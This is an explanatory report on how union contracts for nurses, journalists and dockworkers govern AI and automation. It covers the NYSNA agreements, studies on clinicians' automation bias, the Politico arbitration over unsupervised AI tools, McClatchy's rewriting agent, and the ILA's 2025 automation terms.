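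Members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) at several large private hospitals struck early in 2026 over pay, health benefits, staffing and AI. In February, about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals reached deals that, according to NYSNA, included safeguards on AI for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 4,000 at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a deal later that month, also with AI safeguards. Because the nurses struck over several issues, no one can tell how much of the strike's pressure went toward winning the AI terms.

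Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital on Long Island had already won something similar in bargaining, without a strike. They gained the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it, which Kane, the union's executive director, called a first for nurses' contracts in the state.

The adversarial approach works better for a specific dispute. When Keck Medicine, the University of Southern California's hospital system, announced an acuity system called Clairvia, its nurses thought it less transparent than the old one, which had let them add reasons for rating a patient as sicker. According to a National Nurses United article, they demanded to bargain and asked for a written promise to leave acuity to the bedside nurse. Their demand specified the system, the decision and who should have authority over it, making it much more precise than anything in Kaiser's national text.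 But the nurses made it after the hospital had chosen the product, when changing course would cost more.

Kaiser's arrangement gives workers a chance to speak earlier and more often. The company has over 3,500 teams of frontline staff and managers that already meet to improve their departments, and under the agreement they are asked to suggest uses for AI. A nurse who knows that an alert will go off every time a patient rolls over may be able to get it fixed before anyone installs it. The arrangement also benefits management. Union representatives told the bargaining group that staff would accept new systems more readily if their own leaders could vouch for them.

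The partnership is weak when the two sides disagree. Management holds five of the task force's ten seats, so its members can block any recommendation, and Kaiser can ignore the ones that pass. The agreement leaves local bargaining in place, so a Kaiser union can still demand to negotiate over a system's effects. It could also use its legal right to relevant information to ask about the systems on a particular ward, even though it did not get an inventory of all of them. Joint committees probably work best for a union that is also ready to use those rights. Kochan and colleagues themselves argue that workers need some leverage as well as formal structures.

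### Does the person catch the error?

A human-role guarantee in a hospital is meant to protect patients as well as jobs. It can protect patients only if nurses and doctors notice when the software is wrong, and recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

In the most relevant study, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten real past cases and judged which patients were heading for an emergency. The study compared their performance alone and with three versions of an AI aid, some of which explained the prediction. Participants performed more than 50% better with the AI than without it when it was most accurate, but roughly 100% worse on the same measure when it was most misleading. The pattern held for all three versions, so explanations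 did not prevent the drop in performance. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might resist bad advice better.

Doctors with training in AI also deferred to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, where they learned that such systems make mistakes. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice, which they were free to reject. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with sound advice.

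People may also lose the skill they need to overrule a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there had got used to AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients beforehand and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and the later patients or workloads may have differed. If the effect is real, a guarantee that a person must be able to take over becomes less effective each year that staff don't practise working without the AI.

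Clinicians can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested a system that checked clinicians' decisions at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. The clinicians kept the final say. Over nearly 40,000 visits, those with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At first, more than a third of visits with the AI ended with a serious warning unresolved. That share fell to about a fifth after managers coached staff and tracked their responses. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the study. The result complicates the unions' case, because some of the benefit came from persuading clinicians to overrule the software less.

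Both sides can use the result of a large American trial of CONCERN, an alert that looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, such as extra checks of vital signs or notes at unusual times. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025), Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units to use the alert or carry on as usual, and followed about 60,900 hospital stays. Patients in units with the alert had a 36% lower risk of death, and their stays were 11% shorter. The software passed nurses' judgment on to the rest of the team instead of competing with it. Slides that Rossetti (2026) presented to nurses quote a nurse who welcomed AI but wanted "some built-in component for clinical judgment".

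On this evidence, a person who is present does not reliably correct a bad system, though a good system and an attentive team can do better together. The results depend heavily on the software's accuracy, which few of the contract terms address.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. One of the two faults he found is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to the software when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, and requiring "meaningful" oversight does not change that.

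Green's second criticism is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it instead of showing that the algorithm works. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame rather than the people who built or bought the system. Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review the decision.

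He was writing about governments, but a hospital could behave the same way. Suppose it installs a sepsis alert that misses half the cases, and agrees to a clause assuring nurses that their clinical judgment always comes first. If a patient dies, the hospital can fault a nurse who followed the alert for not using her judgment, or one who overruled it for ignoring the alert. The clause makes nurses responsible for the software's errors without giving them any say in whether the hospital keeps it. The same worry applies to newsroom contracts that require an editor to oversee AI.

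### What would make an override real

The evidence for Green's first criticism comes largely from people who had little time, no say over the tool and no protection if they were wrong. The best reply to him on the nurses' behalf is that a union contract can change those conditions.

Protection from discipline may matter most. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), Lisa Bannon of The Wall Street Journal described Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. Beebe thought the alert was wrong because leukaemia can raise the white-cell count, which such alerts use to detect sepsis. She could override it with a doctor's approval but said she risked discipline if she was mistaken, so she followed the alert and drew the patient's blood. An earlier National Nurses United survey, which Bannon also reported, suggests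 that her position was common. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to do something they thought was not in a patient's interest. Among those 250 or so, 17% could override the prompt, 34% needed permission to do so and 31% could not override it. The survey has the same sampling problems as the later one.

Most union contracts already forbid discipline without just cause, so a nurse in Beebe's position could take a penalty to arbitration, but she would have to rely on an arbitrator to decide afterwards that her judgment was reasonable. A clause could instead bar discipline for any override that a nurse makes in good faith and explains in the record. The hospital would still need to be able to act against someone who repeatedly ignored sound warnings.

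*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that only 12% of the patients flagged by a common sepsis alert at a Michigan hospital had sepsis. The alert's maker has since revised it. At the 12% rate, if a proper check takes ten minutes, nurses need nearly 17 hours to check 100 flagged patients and find the 12 with sepsis. A nurse with five patients has time for her share of these checks, but one with eight will start dismissing alerts without checking them.

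An enforceable staffing clause supports nurses' right to override AI even if it doesn't mention AI. In 2023 an arbitrator enforcing such a clause ordered Mount Sinai to pay about $127,000 to nurses in its neonatal intensive care unit who had worked short-staffed. The 2026 contract at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist Hospital protects nurses' clinical judgment and stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a tactic that the nurses' union, NYSNA, blames for long delays in staffing cases. The arbitration rule may protect nurses' judgment more than the AI clause does, by speeding up staffing cases.

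A contract could make its guarantee of a human role specific by letting a bedside nurse raise a patient's acuity score with a one-line reason, and requiring the hospital to staff to the higher number until a nurse and a manager had reviewed it together. A ward with six nurses might then get a seventh for a 12-hour shift, for perhaps $1,000 including benefits. Managers would worry that nurses would raise every score to get more help, and some nurses might. Managers could audit the reasons, but they could not lower a score on their own.

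None of this answers Green's second criticism, because a rested and protected nurse may still oversee a system that nobody has shown to work. A right to help validate the system comes closer to answering it. The University of California's nurses could use theirs to ask for a trial on the hospital's own patients, with nurses' assessments alongside the software's, before the alert affects anyone's care. They could also ask the hospital to record every override and compare it with what happened to the patient. Either check might reveal the nurses' mistakes as easily as the software's.

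## Newsrooms, 2024 to 2026: an AI clause tested in arbitration

The clearest American test of a contract's promise of human oversight came at Politico, a politics and policy news outlet. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken its union contract by launching two AI tools without the notice, bargaining and oversight it had promised. Six months later Politico agreed to end both tools. Its journalists belong to the PEN Guild, which represents more than 225 people at Politico and its energy and environment publication, E&E News. The guild's parent union, the NewsGuild, is part of the Communications Workers of America.

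### What Politico signed in 2024

The guild formed in 2021 and reached its first contract after 20 months of talks, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The contract runs from February 1, 2024 to January 31, 2027 (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024). Its article on AI begins by conceding that "POLITICO may adopt new AI technology."

The company must give 60 days' notice of new AI that will "materially and substantively impact bargaining unit job duties" or that may lead to layoffs. If the guild asks, the company must bargain in good faith during those 60 days, but only over the effects. If they reach no agreement, the company may implement its final proposal, so this part of the article can delay a tool by two months but can't stop it.

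The contract also contains a human-role guarantee that Politico can't avoid by bargaining for 60 days. When the company or its employees use AI to help with newsgathering, they must follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The contract's examples of newsgathering are the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". The contract does not define oversight, so an editor might have to approve each item before publication or might only have to watch and fix mistakes.

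Most of the remaining terms deal with layoffs caused by AI. For the first 15 months, until about May 1, 2025, Politico could not lay off anyone past probation because of AI. Since then it has only had to "seek to" make such cuts through attrition. Where practicable, it must offer retraining to people whose jobs are at risk. Anyone it lays off because of AI gets ten weeks' severance on top of the usual amount and stays on a rehiring list for nine months instead of four. A reporter with six years' service on the 2026 minimum salary of about $78,000 would receive 22 weeks' pay, or roughly $33,000, including $15,000 from the AI terms.

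The contract also has a broad management-rights article, which reserves technology and editorial decisions to the company and keeps most of them out of arbitration. But the guild won an exception under which Politico may introduce technology "consistent with any provisions in this Agreement regarding the use of Artificial Intelligence". This helped the guild answer any claim that management alone could choose the tools.

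### Summaries and reports without an editor

Politico introduced the first tool, Live Summaries, at the Democratic National Convention in August 2024. The software summarised events as they happened and posted the results on Politico's home page. The company used it again for the vice-presidential debate that October. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union says the company removed these errors quietly instead of following its normal procedure for corrections.

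The second tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, a policy service. When a subscriber asked about a narrow policy subject, the tool drew on Politico's archive to write a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to journalists' articles. Some reports described *Roe v. Wade* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. Others included invented lobbying causes for groups that don't exist.

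Report-Builder operated at the highest degree of autonomy, with no human involved between the subscriber's request and the finished report. Live Summaries is harder to classify. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, summarising testimony from the arbitration, describes it as under editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. At that speed, an editor nominally monitoring the system may have no real chance to intervene.

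### The arbitration, point by point

The hearing took place on July 11, 2025. Most accounts of the award rely on the summary and excerpts in NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), so they may leave out findings that favored the company.

Politico argued for a narrow meaning of newsgathering, and the arbitrator rejected it. TokenRing (2025), a newswire item that is a weaker source than the guild's excerpts, quotes him as writing that he could hardly imagine a more literal example of newsgathering than "to capture a live feed for ...". The contract's wording supports him, since its examples of newsgathering include collecting and recording information. Report-Builder is a less obvious case because it worked from articles that reporters had already researched and published. But the contract's examples also include the "organization" of information,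 which fairly describes turning an archive into a policy report. The arbitrator found that this tool, too, lacked the oversight the contract required.

Management's main defence of Report-Builder was that it sat "outside the newsroom". Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that product and engineering teams had built it and that editorial staff did not review its output, so the newsroom's standards did not apply. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays this testimony from a transcript that the journalism site Nieman Lab obtained. When asked whether he would publish some of the faulty output on Politico's site, Schatz said no, because the information did "not reflect reality". He also said it was "not an article".

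This defence has some merit, because the guild represents editorial staff and publishers sell databases and other products that no journalist controls. But the oversight duty covers AI used by "POLITICO or its employees", which includes engineers as well as editors. The defence was also circular, because the company cited the lack of editorial review as a reason it owed none. If the arbitrator had accepted it, any employer could avoid an oversight clause by giving the work to a department with no one to oversee it.

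The duty to give notice depended on whether the tools changed journalists' work, and no journalist had to operate them. The arbitrator still found that Politico owed notice and bargaining in both cases, so he evidently thought the effect was large enough. The guild's general counsel, Amos Laor, argues that journalistic integrity is tied to reporters' reputations, their relationship with readers and their ability to do their jobs. A simpler argument is that covering a convention live is a reporter's job, and software was now doing part of it. On either argument, a company may owe notice for a system that takes over some of its employees' work, even if it gives them no new tasks.

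The arbitrator found that Politico had posted the live summaries at the top of its home page without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. Subscribers received Report-Builder's reports with no editorial review, and Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him calling some of the contents "erroneous and even absurd". Because the breach was so plain, the award gives little guidance on how much oversight is enough, though it suggests that deleting an error after publication is too little. The case would have been closer if an editor had glanced at each summary for five seconds before it went up, but trials with doctors and nurses suggest that such an editor would miss many errors.

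The arbitrator also wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a publisher might take the word "yet" as a reason to try again with a better one. The oversight clause would still apply, because it has no exception for accurate software. Politico would break the contract if it used AI for newsgathering with nobody overseeing it, even if every sentence were correct.

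### Twenty-one months to a shutdown

| Date | Event | Months since the first grievances |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Live Summaries covers the convention, and the guild files grievances | 0 |
| March 2025 | Report-Builder goes live | 7 |
| July 11, 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 11 |
| November 26, 2025 | Ruling for the guild | 15 |
| May 2026 | Politico agrees to shut down both tools | 21 |

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the ruling and would keep to the contract. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints their statement, in which they also said that technology companies were changing how people read the news, that "we must adapt quickly", and that Politico did not plan "on being left behind". Politico's owner, the German publisher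 Axel Springer, wants its staff to use AI in all areas of their work.

After the ruling that Politico had broken the contract, the guild and the company negotiated for months over a remedy. According to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*, Politico then agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries.

That is more than the contract promised. Politico could have made both tools comply by giving notice, bargaining for 60 days and assigning editors to oversee them. The contract also bars an arbitrator from adding to its terms, so the guild might have struggled to win a permanent shutdown through arbitration.

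The union's announcement does not explain why the company gave way. One possible reason is that oversight would have made Report-Builder pointless, because its main attraction was speed. A duty of human oversight can amount almost to a ban on such a product. If subscribers requested 200 reports a day and an editor needed 15 minutes to check each one, the checking would take 50 hours a day, the work of about six full-time editors, and subscribers would no longer get an instant answer.

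The outcome is less impressive as enforcement. The shutdown agreement came 21 months after the first grievances, a delay that took up more than half of the contract's three-year term. That figure fits only Live Summaries, since subscribers did not get Report-Builder until March 2025 and apparently had it for about 14 months. Live Summaries had already misinformed readers during two events in 2024, and a promise in 2026 not to bring it back did not help those readers.

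The union announced no damages, so the dispute probably did Politico little harm beyond legal fees, bad publicity and whatever it had spent on the tools. Obeying the contract would also have been easy. If the company had given notice by June 20, 2024, it could have run AI summaries from the convention's first day, August 19, with editors overseeing them. A company that plans ahead should therefore prefer to comply, but one in a hurry might reasonably expect to use a tool for a year or more before anyone makes it stop.

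Part of the delay came from the contract itself. Holding two rounds of grievance meetings and choosing an arbitrator can take up to 100 business days, or about five months. The contract sets no deadline for the hearing or the ruling, and it does not require the company to suspend a disputed tool in the meantime. A suspension requirement, which the Canadian public employees' union proposes for systems it suspects of bias, would have given Politico its own reason to want a quick hearing.

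### Whom the award binds, and until when

The NewsGuild described the ruling as an important precedent for the whole American news industry, but an arbitration award legally binds only the employer and the union that signed the contract. An arbitrator in a dispute at another newspaper may find the Politico award persuasive, but must apply a different contract and is free to disagree. The ruling also concerned what Wang (2025), writing on a labour-law blog, calls the "unilateral introduction" of the tools, and it gives journalists no general right to keep AI out of a newsroom.

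The ruling's influence is more likely to come through bargaining. Other unions can now point to a clause that worked, and employers' lawyers can see which words to avoid. A company that wanted to exempt its product teams from such a clause would probably try to limit it to AI used "by editorial employees".

At Politico, a later arbitrator would probably follow the ruling while the clause stays the same, but the contract expires on January 31, 2027. If there is no new contract by then, the expiry terms favour management. The management-rights article expressly continues, while the right to arbitrate lasts only "during the term of this Agreement". The company's promise to seek staff cuts through attrition also ends. The 60-day notice rule would probably survive, but the guild would have to take a breach to the Labor Board.

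If Politico launched another unsupervised AI tool in December 2026, the contract could expire before the grievance steps were finished, and the company might argue that the guild had lost its right to arbitration. Once the contract expired, the journalists would regain the right to strike, which they gave up for the length of the contract.

### Other newsroom contracts

The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios that the union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. The number does not measure how strong those provisions are, since a contract that provides for one meeting a year on AI would count the same as Politico's.

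Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, signed a contract with one of the stronger AI clauses in 2024, after its journalists had practised picketing and threatened a walkout. CWA (2026) reports that the contract forbids layoffs due to generative AI and the use of AI to reduce salaries. A joint subcommittee receives advance notice of planned AI uses and evaluates them, and the company must conspicuously label AI-generated content. Nieman Lab notes that the contract does not restrict which editorial tasks AI may do, so AI could draft a whole article, but any such content needs "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities".

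ABC News bargains with the Writers Guild of America East instead of the NewsGuild. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that ABC's three-year contract protects current employees from layoffs due to generative AI and requires the company to give notice before bringing AI into newsroom work.

| Contract | Notice and talks | Human role | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 60 days' notice and bargaining over effects | Oversight of AI used in newsgathering | No AI layoffs for 15 months, then extra severance |
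| Ziff Davis | Advance notice to a joint subcommittee | Editors direct and review AI-generated content | No layoffs or pay cuts due to generative AI |
| ABC News | Advance notice, bargaining over effects and meetings twice a year | None among the reported terms | No layoffs of current staff due to generative AI |

The Ziff Davis wording would have covered both Politico tools with much less argument. It applies to anything generative AI produces, so the union would not have had to prove that a summary was newsgathering. It also requires the reviewer to be someone with editing duties. The Ziff Davis ban on AI layoffs is broader than Politico's, though it could be hard to enforce. A publisher that cuts staff after adopting AI can usually blame falling advertising revenue, and the union would then have to show that AI was the real cause.

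None of these contracts gives the union a veto. Staff at EdSource, a non-profit site that covers education in California, sought one in April 2026 by demanding that both the union and management approve any generative AI tool. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes their campaign and several others that spring, including a one-day strike, partly over AI, at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom.

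Some employers that already follow a rule on human oversight refuse to put it in a contract. The New York Times' editorial principles forbid generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Yet in April 2026, its managers rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one requiring human oversight of any AI use. The company says it wants the flexibility to change its safeguards as the technology develops. ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, similarly said it was "just too soon" to make commitments in a multiyear contract. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* argues that employers must at least negotiate when AI does union members' work, though the Labor Board has not settled the question.

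Politico's experience counts against the argument that it is too soon to write AI rules into union contracts. Its clause named no product but still covered a tool the company launched 13 months after the contract took effect. Employers have better grounds to worry about a word like "oversight", because an arbitrator may decide years later what it requires, but they could define the word in the contract.

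### McClatchy's rewriting tool

The newspaper chain McClatchy uses a "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude, to rewrite its reporters' stories for different lengths, formats and audiences. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, quotes a Northwest Labor Press report about one such story at the Tacoma News Tribune. A reporter had written about a local man who carries his golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar. A few weeks later, a colleague found the story on the site again, in choppier prose and without the reporter's byline.

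Unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee, the Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman have filed grievances, along with the guild that represents several newsrooms in Washington State. They allege that McClatchy broke contract terms requiring advance notice of major technological changes. McClatchy could reply that the tool is not a major change because it only automates the repackaging that newspapers have always done.

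An oversight clause like Politico's might not help reporters at the Sacramento Bee much. The paper's AI-assisted stories carry the name of the editor who worked on them, so a person seems to review the output. Many of the reporters' complaints are instead about credit and consent. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," Ariane Lange, the vice chair of the Bee's union, told the Columbia Journalism Review.

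McClatchy's journalists bargain through several regional unions, so the company's treatment of bylines varies by paper. The Bee ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, and its reporters withhold their names from the rewritten stories. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, the same kind of story carries the reporter's name and the note "Produced with AI assistance". Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said at a training session that "to let AI have credit hurts my heart", according to reporters who attended. She has also said that the company will use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract does not prohibit it.

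Reporters may also feel pressure to agree. At the Idaho Statesman, managers track page views, and staff worry that they will fall behind if they keep their names off the AI versions. Bryan Clark, an officer of the paper's union, said members might not oppose some uses of the tool.

A right to withhold a byline is easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether the reporter's name is on the page. Politico's journalists have one too, in an article of their contract that does not mention AI. But such a right limits only the use of the reporter's name, so McClatchy can still have the software rewrite the story and publish the result. Lange, who covers traffic deaths in Sacramento, can keep her name off an AI version of an article, but she still has to explain to bereaved families that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

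## East and Gulf Coast docks, 2024 to 2026: banning machines that need nobody

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have come closer than McClatchy's journalists to keeping machines out of their workplace. Until September 30, 2030, the contract of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), bars container terminals and cargo machines that run with no human involvement. The union has had such a ban since 2018. In October 2024 it struck for higher pay and to extend the ban to semi-automated cranes. It won higher pay but accepted a compromise that lets employers install more of these cranes if a union member controls much of the cranes' work.

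### A strike over a ban the union already had

One master contract covers about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Their union bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. When the old contract expired on September 30, 2024, the employers were offering a raise of nearly 50% and proposing to keep "the current language around automation and semi-automation", according to gCaptain. The union rejected the offer, and its members stopped work at 36 ports.

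USMX and ILA's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2018) already ruled out fully automated terminals and equipment for six years. It allowed semi-automated equipment only after both sides had agreed on staffing levels and workforce protections. Harold Daggett, the union's president, now wanted "absolute airtight" wording against both full automation and semi-automation.

The strike ended after three days with a deal on wages alone. *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* (Baertlein, 2025) reported that it drove up shipping prices and left a backlog of cargo. The two sides extended the old contract until January 15, 2025 and left automation for later, according to Fortune (2024). The top basic rate would rise 62% over six years, from $39 an hour to $63, and it has stood at $54 since October 2026. But members would get the raise only if the two sides settled everything else,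 so the employers could withhold it while they argued about automation.

Talks broke down in November. ILA (2024) told members that the employers had opened by promising to propose neither full nor semi-automation, then announced plans for semi-automation. In USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), the employers replied that they wanted only equipment "already allowed under the current contract agreements". This was partly true, since the 2018 terms allowed new semi-automated equipment only after the union had agreed to the staffing.

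Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders in December and publicly opposed port automation, according to The Maritime Executive. The two sides reached an agreement on technology in January 2025, about a week before the extension expired. Supply Chain Dive reports that nearly 99% of those voting ratified the contract. The employers faced the threat of a second strike and an incoming president who had sided with the union, so the settlement is poor evidence of how much either side valued the cranes.

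### What a semi-automated crane does by itself

The machine in dispute was the rail-mounted gantry crane, a steel frame that straddles a block of stacked containers and travels along it on rails. Employers installed the East Coast's first semi-automated ones at a terminal in Virginia nearly two decades ago. The union says employers persuaded its leaders that the cranes would help create thousands of jobs. In *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president and Harold Daggett's son, partly blames the contract of that period, which required employers to give 120 days' notice but then let them install what they liked.

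A dockside crane lifts a container off the ship, and a vehicle called a shuttle carrier takes it to the stack. The yard crane handles every step after that. The table shows who controls each step on the older cranes, and who would control it on new ones under the most natural reading of the 2025 contract.

| Step | Cranes already in use | New cranes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the container at the dock end of the stack | Software | Operator |
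| Carry it along the rails and stack it | Software | Operator, with software to help place it |
| Rearrange the stack overnight for the next day's trucks | Software | Not specified |
| Fetch the container and carry it to the truck lane | Software | Operator, with software to help |
| Lower it the last six feet onto the truck | Operator with a joystick | Operator |

On the older cranes, an operator handles the last step because trucks are less predictable than stacks. A truck may stop a few inches out of place, with its driver standing beside it. The operator often sits in an office, watches through cameras and serves several cranes in turn.

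Daggett says 95% of the work is automated. He doesn't explain how he measured this, but Baertlein describes much the same cycle. The human share sounds even smaller in *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress. It defines semi-automated equipment as needing a person to guide containers "for the final inches of movement". Daggett asks how long before employers automate that part too.

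### What the 2025 terms forbid and allow

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, signed on March 11, 2025, bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated "container handling equipment" during its term, and defines fully automated as "devoid of human interaction". The ban on terminals has little practical effect for now. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, found that no fully automated container terminal existed yet, Freight News reported. The ban on equipment matters more, because driverless vehicles do exist. GAO found automated guided vehicles, which carry containers between ship and stack, at seven of the ten foreign ports it reviewed and at one of the ten largest American ones.

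The definition could cause disputes about supervised machines. If someone in a control room watches twenty driverless vehicles and can stop any of them, an employer might argue that the vehicles are not "devoid of human interaction" and that the ban covers only machines nobody supervises. The union could answer that watching a machine is not interacting with it, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

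Two other bans are clearer. One forbids any port from using remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, even though a person controls every movement. It therefore restricts where the operator sits rather than the crane's autonomy. None of the ten largest American ports had such cranes in June 2023, but six of the ten foreign ports did.

The other concerns clerks, who record what enters and leaves. Employers may not hand clerical work to "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing". Software may still read a truck's number plate or a container's code, but a joint technology committee of the union and the employers must consider any such system that affects clerks' work. A clerk must also check every truck movement at the gate by eye, in real time and "not from a recording". Few contracts protect a human task so specifically, though a rushed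 clerk may still approve whatever the software displays.

Under the contract, yard cranes that were in service when the parties signed may keep their existing staffing and software. On new cranes, a union operator must have "control of the vertical and horizontal movement of cargoes" when the crane serves ships or trucks. The operator may work remotely, with help from sensors and software. While a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it must have at least one operator for each machine.

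The operator clause does not mention the overnight reshuffling, when the crane serves neither ships nor trucks. Under another article of the contract, clerks enter the instructions for those moves, which may be enough human interaction to satisfy the ban. The one-operator minimum does not apply when a terminal is serving only ships or only trucks. The local union and employer negotiate the staffing for ship-only work, and the clause does not mention truck-only work.

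An appendix meant to show that people can run these cranes may also help employers. It cites ports "where humans control complex tasks while automation handles repetitive motions". An employer could argue from this that the contract lets software stack the containers and leave the truck to the operator, as the old cranes do. The union has the better argument, because the main clause requires human control of the movement itself. But the contract sends disputes over software assistance to arbitration, so the limit may differ from port to port.

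The contract gives members much less than the "full protections against automation" that Harold Daggett told them it provided. He had demanded an end to semi-automation, but the contract preserves the existing cranes and permits new ones. The union's joint statement with the employers at the signing, in ILA's *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* (2025), more accurately describes the contract as "a framework for implementing technologies" that would protect current jobs and create more.

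### From the first letter to the purchase order

An employer must go through the procedure before it buys any equipment, software or hardware that the technology article covers. It first writes to the local unions and to the two heads of the joint technology committee, which has three members from each side. The letter must describe the system, its effects on safety and productivity, the proposed staffing and any new work for each craft. The employer also certifies that it has not yet bought anything, whereas under many notice clauses the union first hears of a system after the employer has paid for it.

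Suppose a terminal wants ten new yard cranes and sends its letter on January 4, 2027. Local talks may last 120 days, until May 4, and during them the terminal may demonstrate the technology for up to about 30 days. If the talks fail, the joint committee has 30 days, until June 3, to resolve any remaining issues. If the committee deadlocks, the dispute must go to one of two named arbitrators within another 30 days, by July 3. With a ten-day hearing and 30 days for the ruling, the decision would come by August 12, a little over seven months after the letter, which is a modest delay for cranes that will run for decades.

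The arbitrator probably can't refuse the cranes, because the local parties negotiate "implementation", the arbitrator settles the issues they leave open, and the contract lets the employer proceed once that procedure is complete. The arbitrator would therefore decide how many people the terminal needs and what protections they get, subject to the bans and the rules on operator control.

The union may have given up some protections it had under the 2018 settlement, which barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels". Disputes went last to an industry advisor and four committee members, who had 15 days to resolve them, and the settlement had no provision for what happened if they failed. The union could arguably have kept a crane out by never agreeing. The 2018 terms also required the parties to count the positions affected and find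 similar hours for the people in them. The 2025 technology article omits that requirement, though the union might argue that it survives under a general clause preserving terms the new contract did not modify.

In exchange, the union got notice before purchase, a guaranteed role for the crane operator and a way to audit what employers install. The new terms are better for workers at a port that was going to get semi-automated cranes anyway, though the old wording may have been safer for workers at a port without them.

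Small changes can skip the procedure if they do not alter jobs or reduce staffing or hours. The committee's two heads, one from each side, have 15 days to reply, and both must agree. An employer therefore cannot decide alone that an update is minor, whereas it might be able to under Canada's notice law.

### Audits, fines and the right to stop work

The union can ask for an audit of any technology that has gone through the procedure. The audit must begin within 60 days, and an outside auditor chosen by both sides reports within 30 days of finishing. An operator that breaks the technology article owes $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund, which pays workers a supplement based on the tonnage that passes through the port.

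Over a year the fine would come to $3.65 million, roughly the basic pay of 34 experienced dockworkers at $54 an hour. An operator that had replaced a hundred people might find it cheaper to pay the fine. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the breach, or an employer defies a final ruling in a grievance, the union may withhold its labour despite its general promise not to strike. This is a much stronger remedy than the fine because a terminal can't move anything without dockworkers.

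Ordinary grievances also move quickly. A local committee must hear a case within 30 days, and if it doesn't, the side that complained normally wins by default. Either side's leader can ask for expedited arbitration, in which an arbitrator opens a hearing within 24 hours of the notice. Politico's journalists, by contrast, waited about 11 months from their first grievances to a hearing, while the company kept using AI.

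The contract gives a few senior clerks at each terminal read-only access to the system that directs the terminal's machines, to help the union notice breaches hidden in software. The clerks can see who has entered or changed information and review major updates before the terminal installs them. If an update worries them and local talks fail, the dispute goes to the technology committee. If the records suggest that software or a manager has taken over clerks' work, the local union can demand an audit. The access does not cover security updates or changes that do not affect what the software does. Nurses and journalists could benefit from a similar arrangement, since their AI systems are at least as hard to inspect.

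### When the ban runs out

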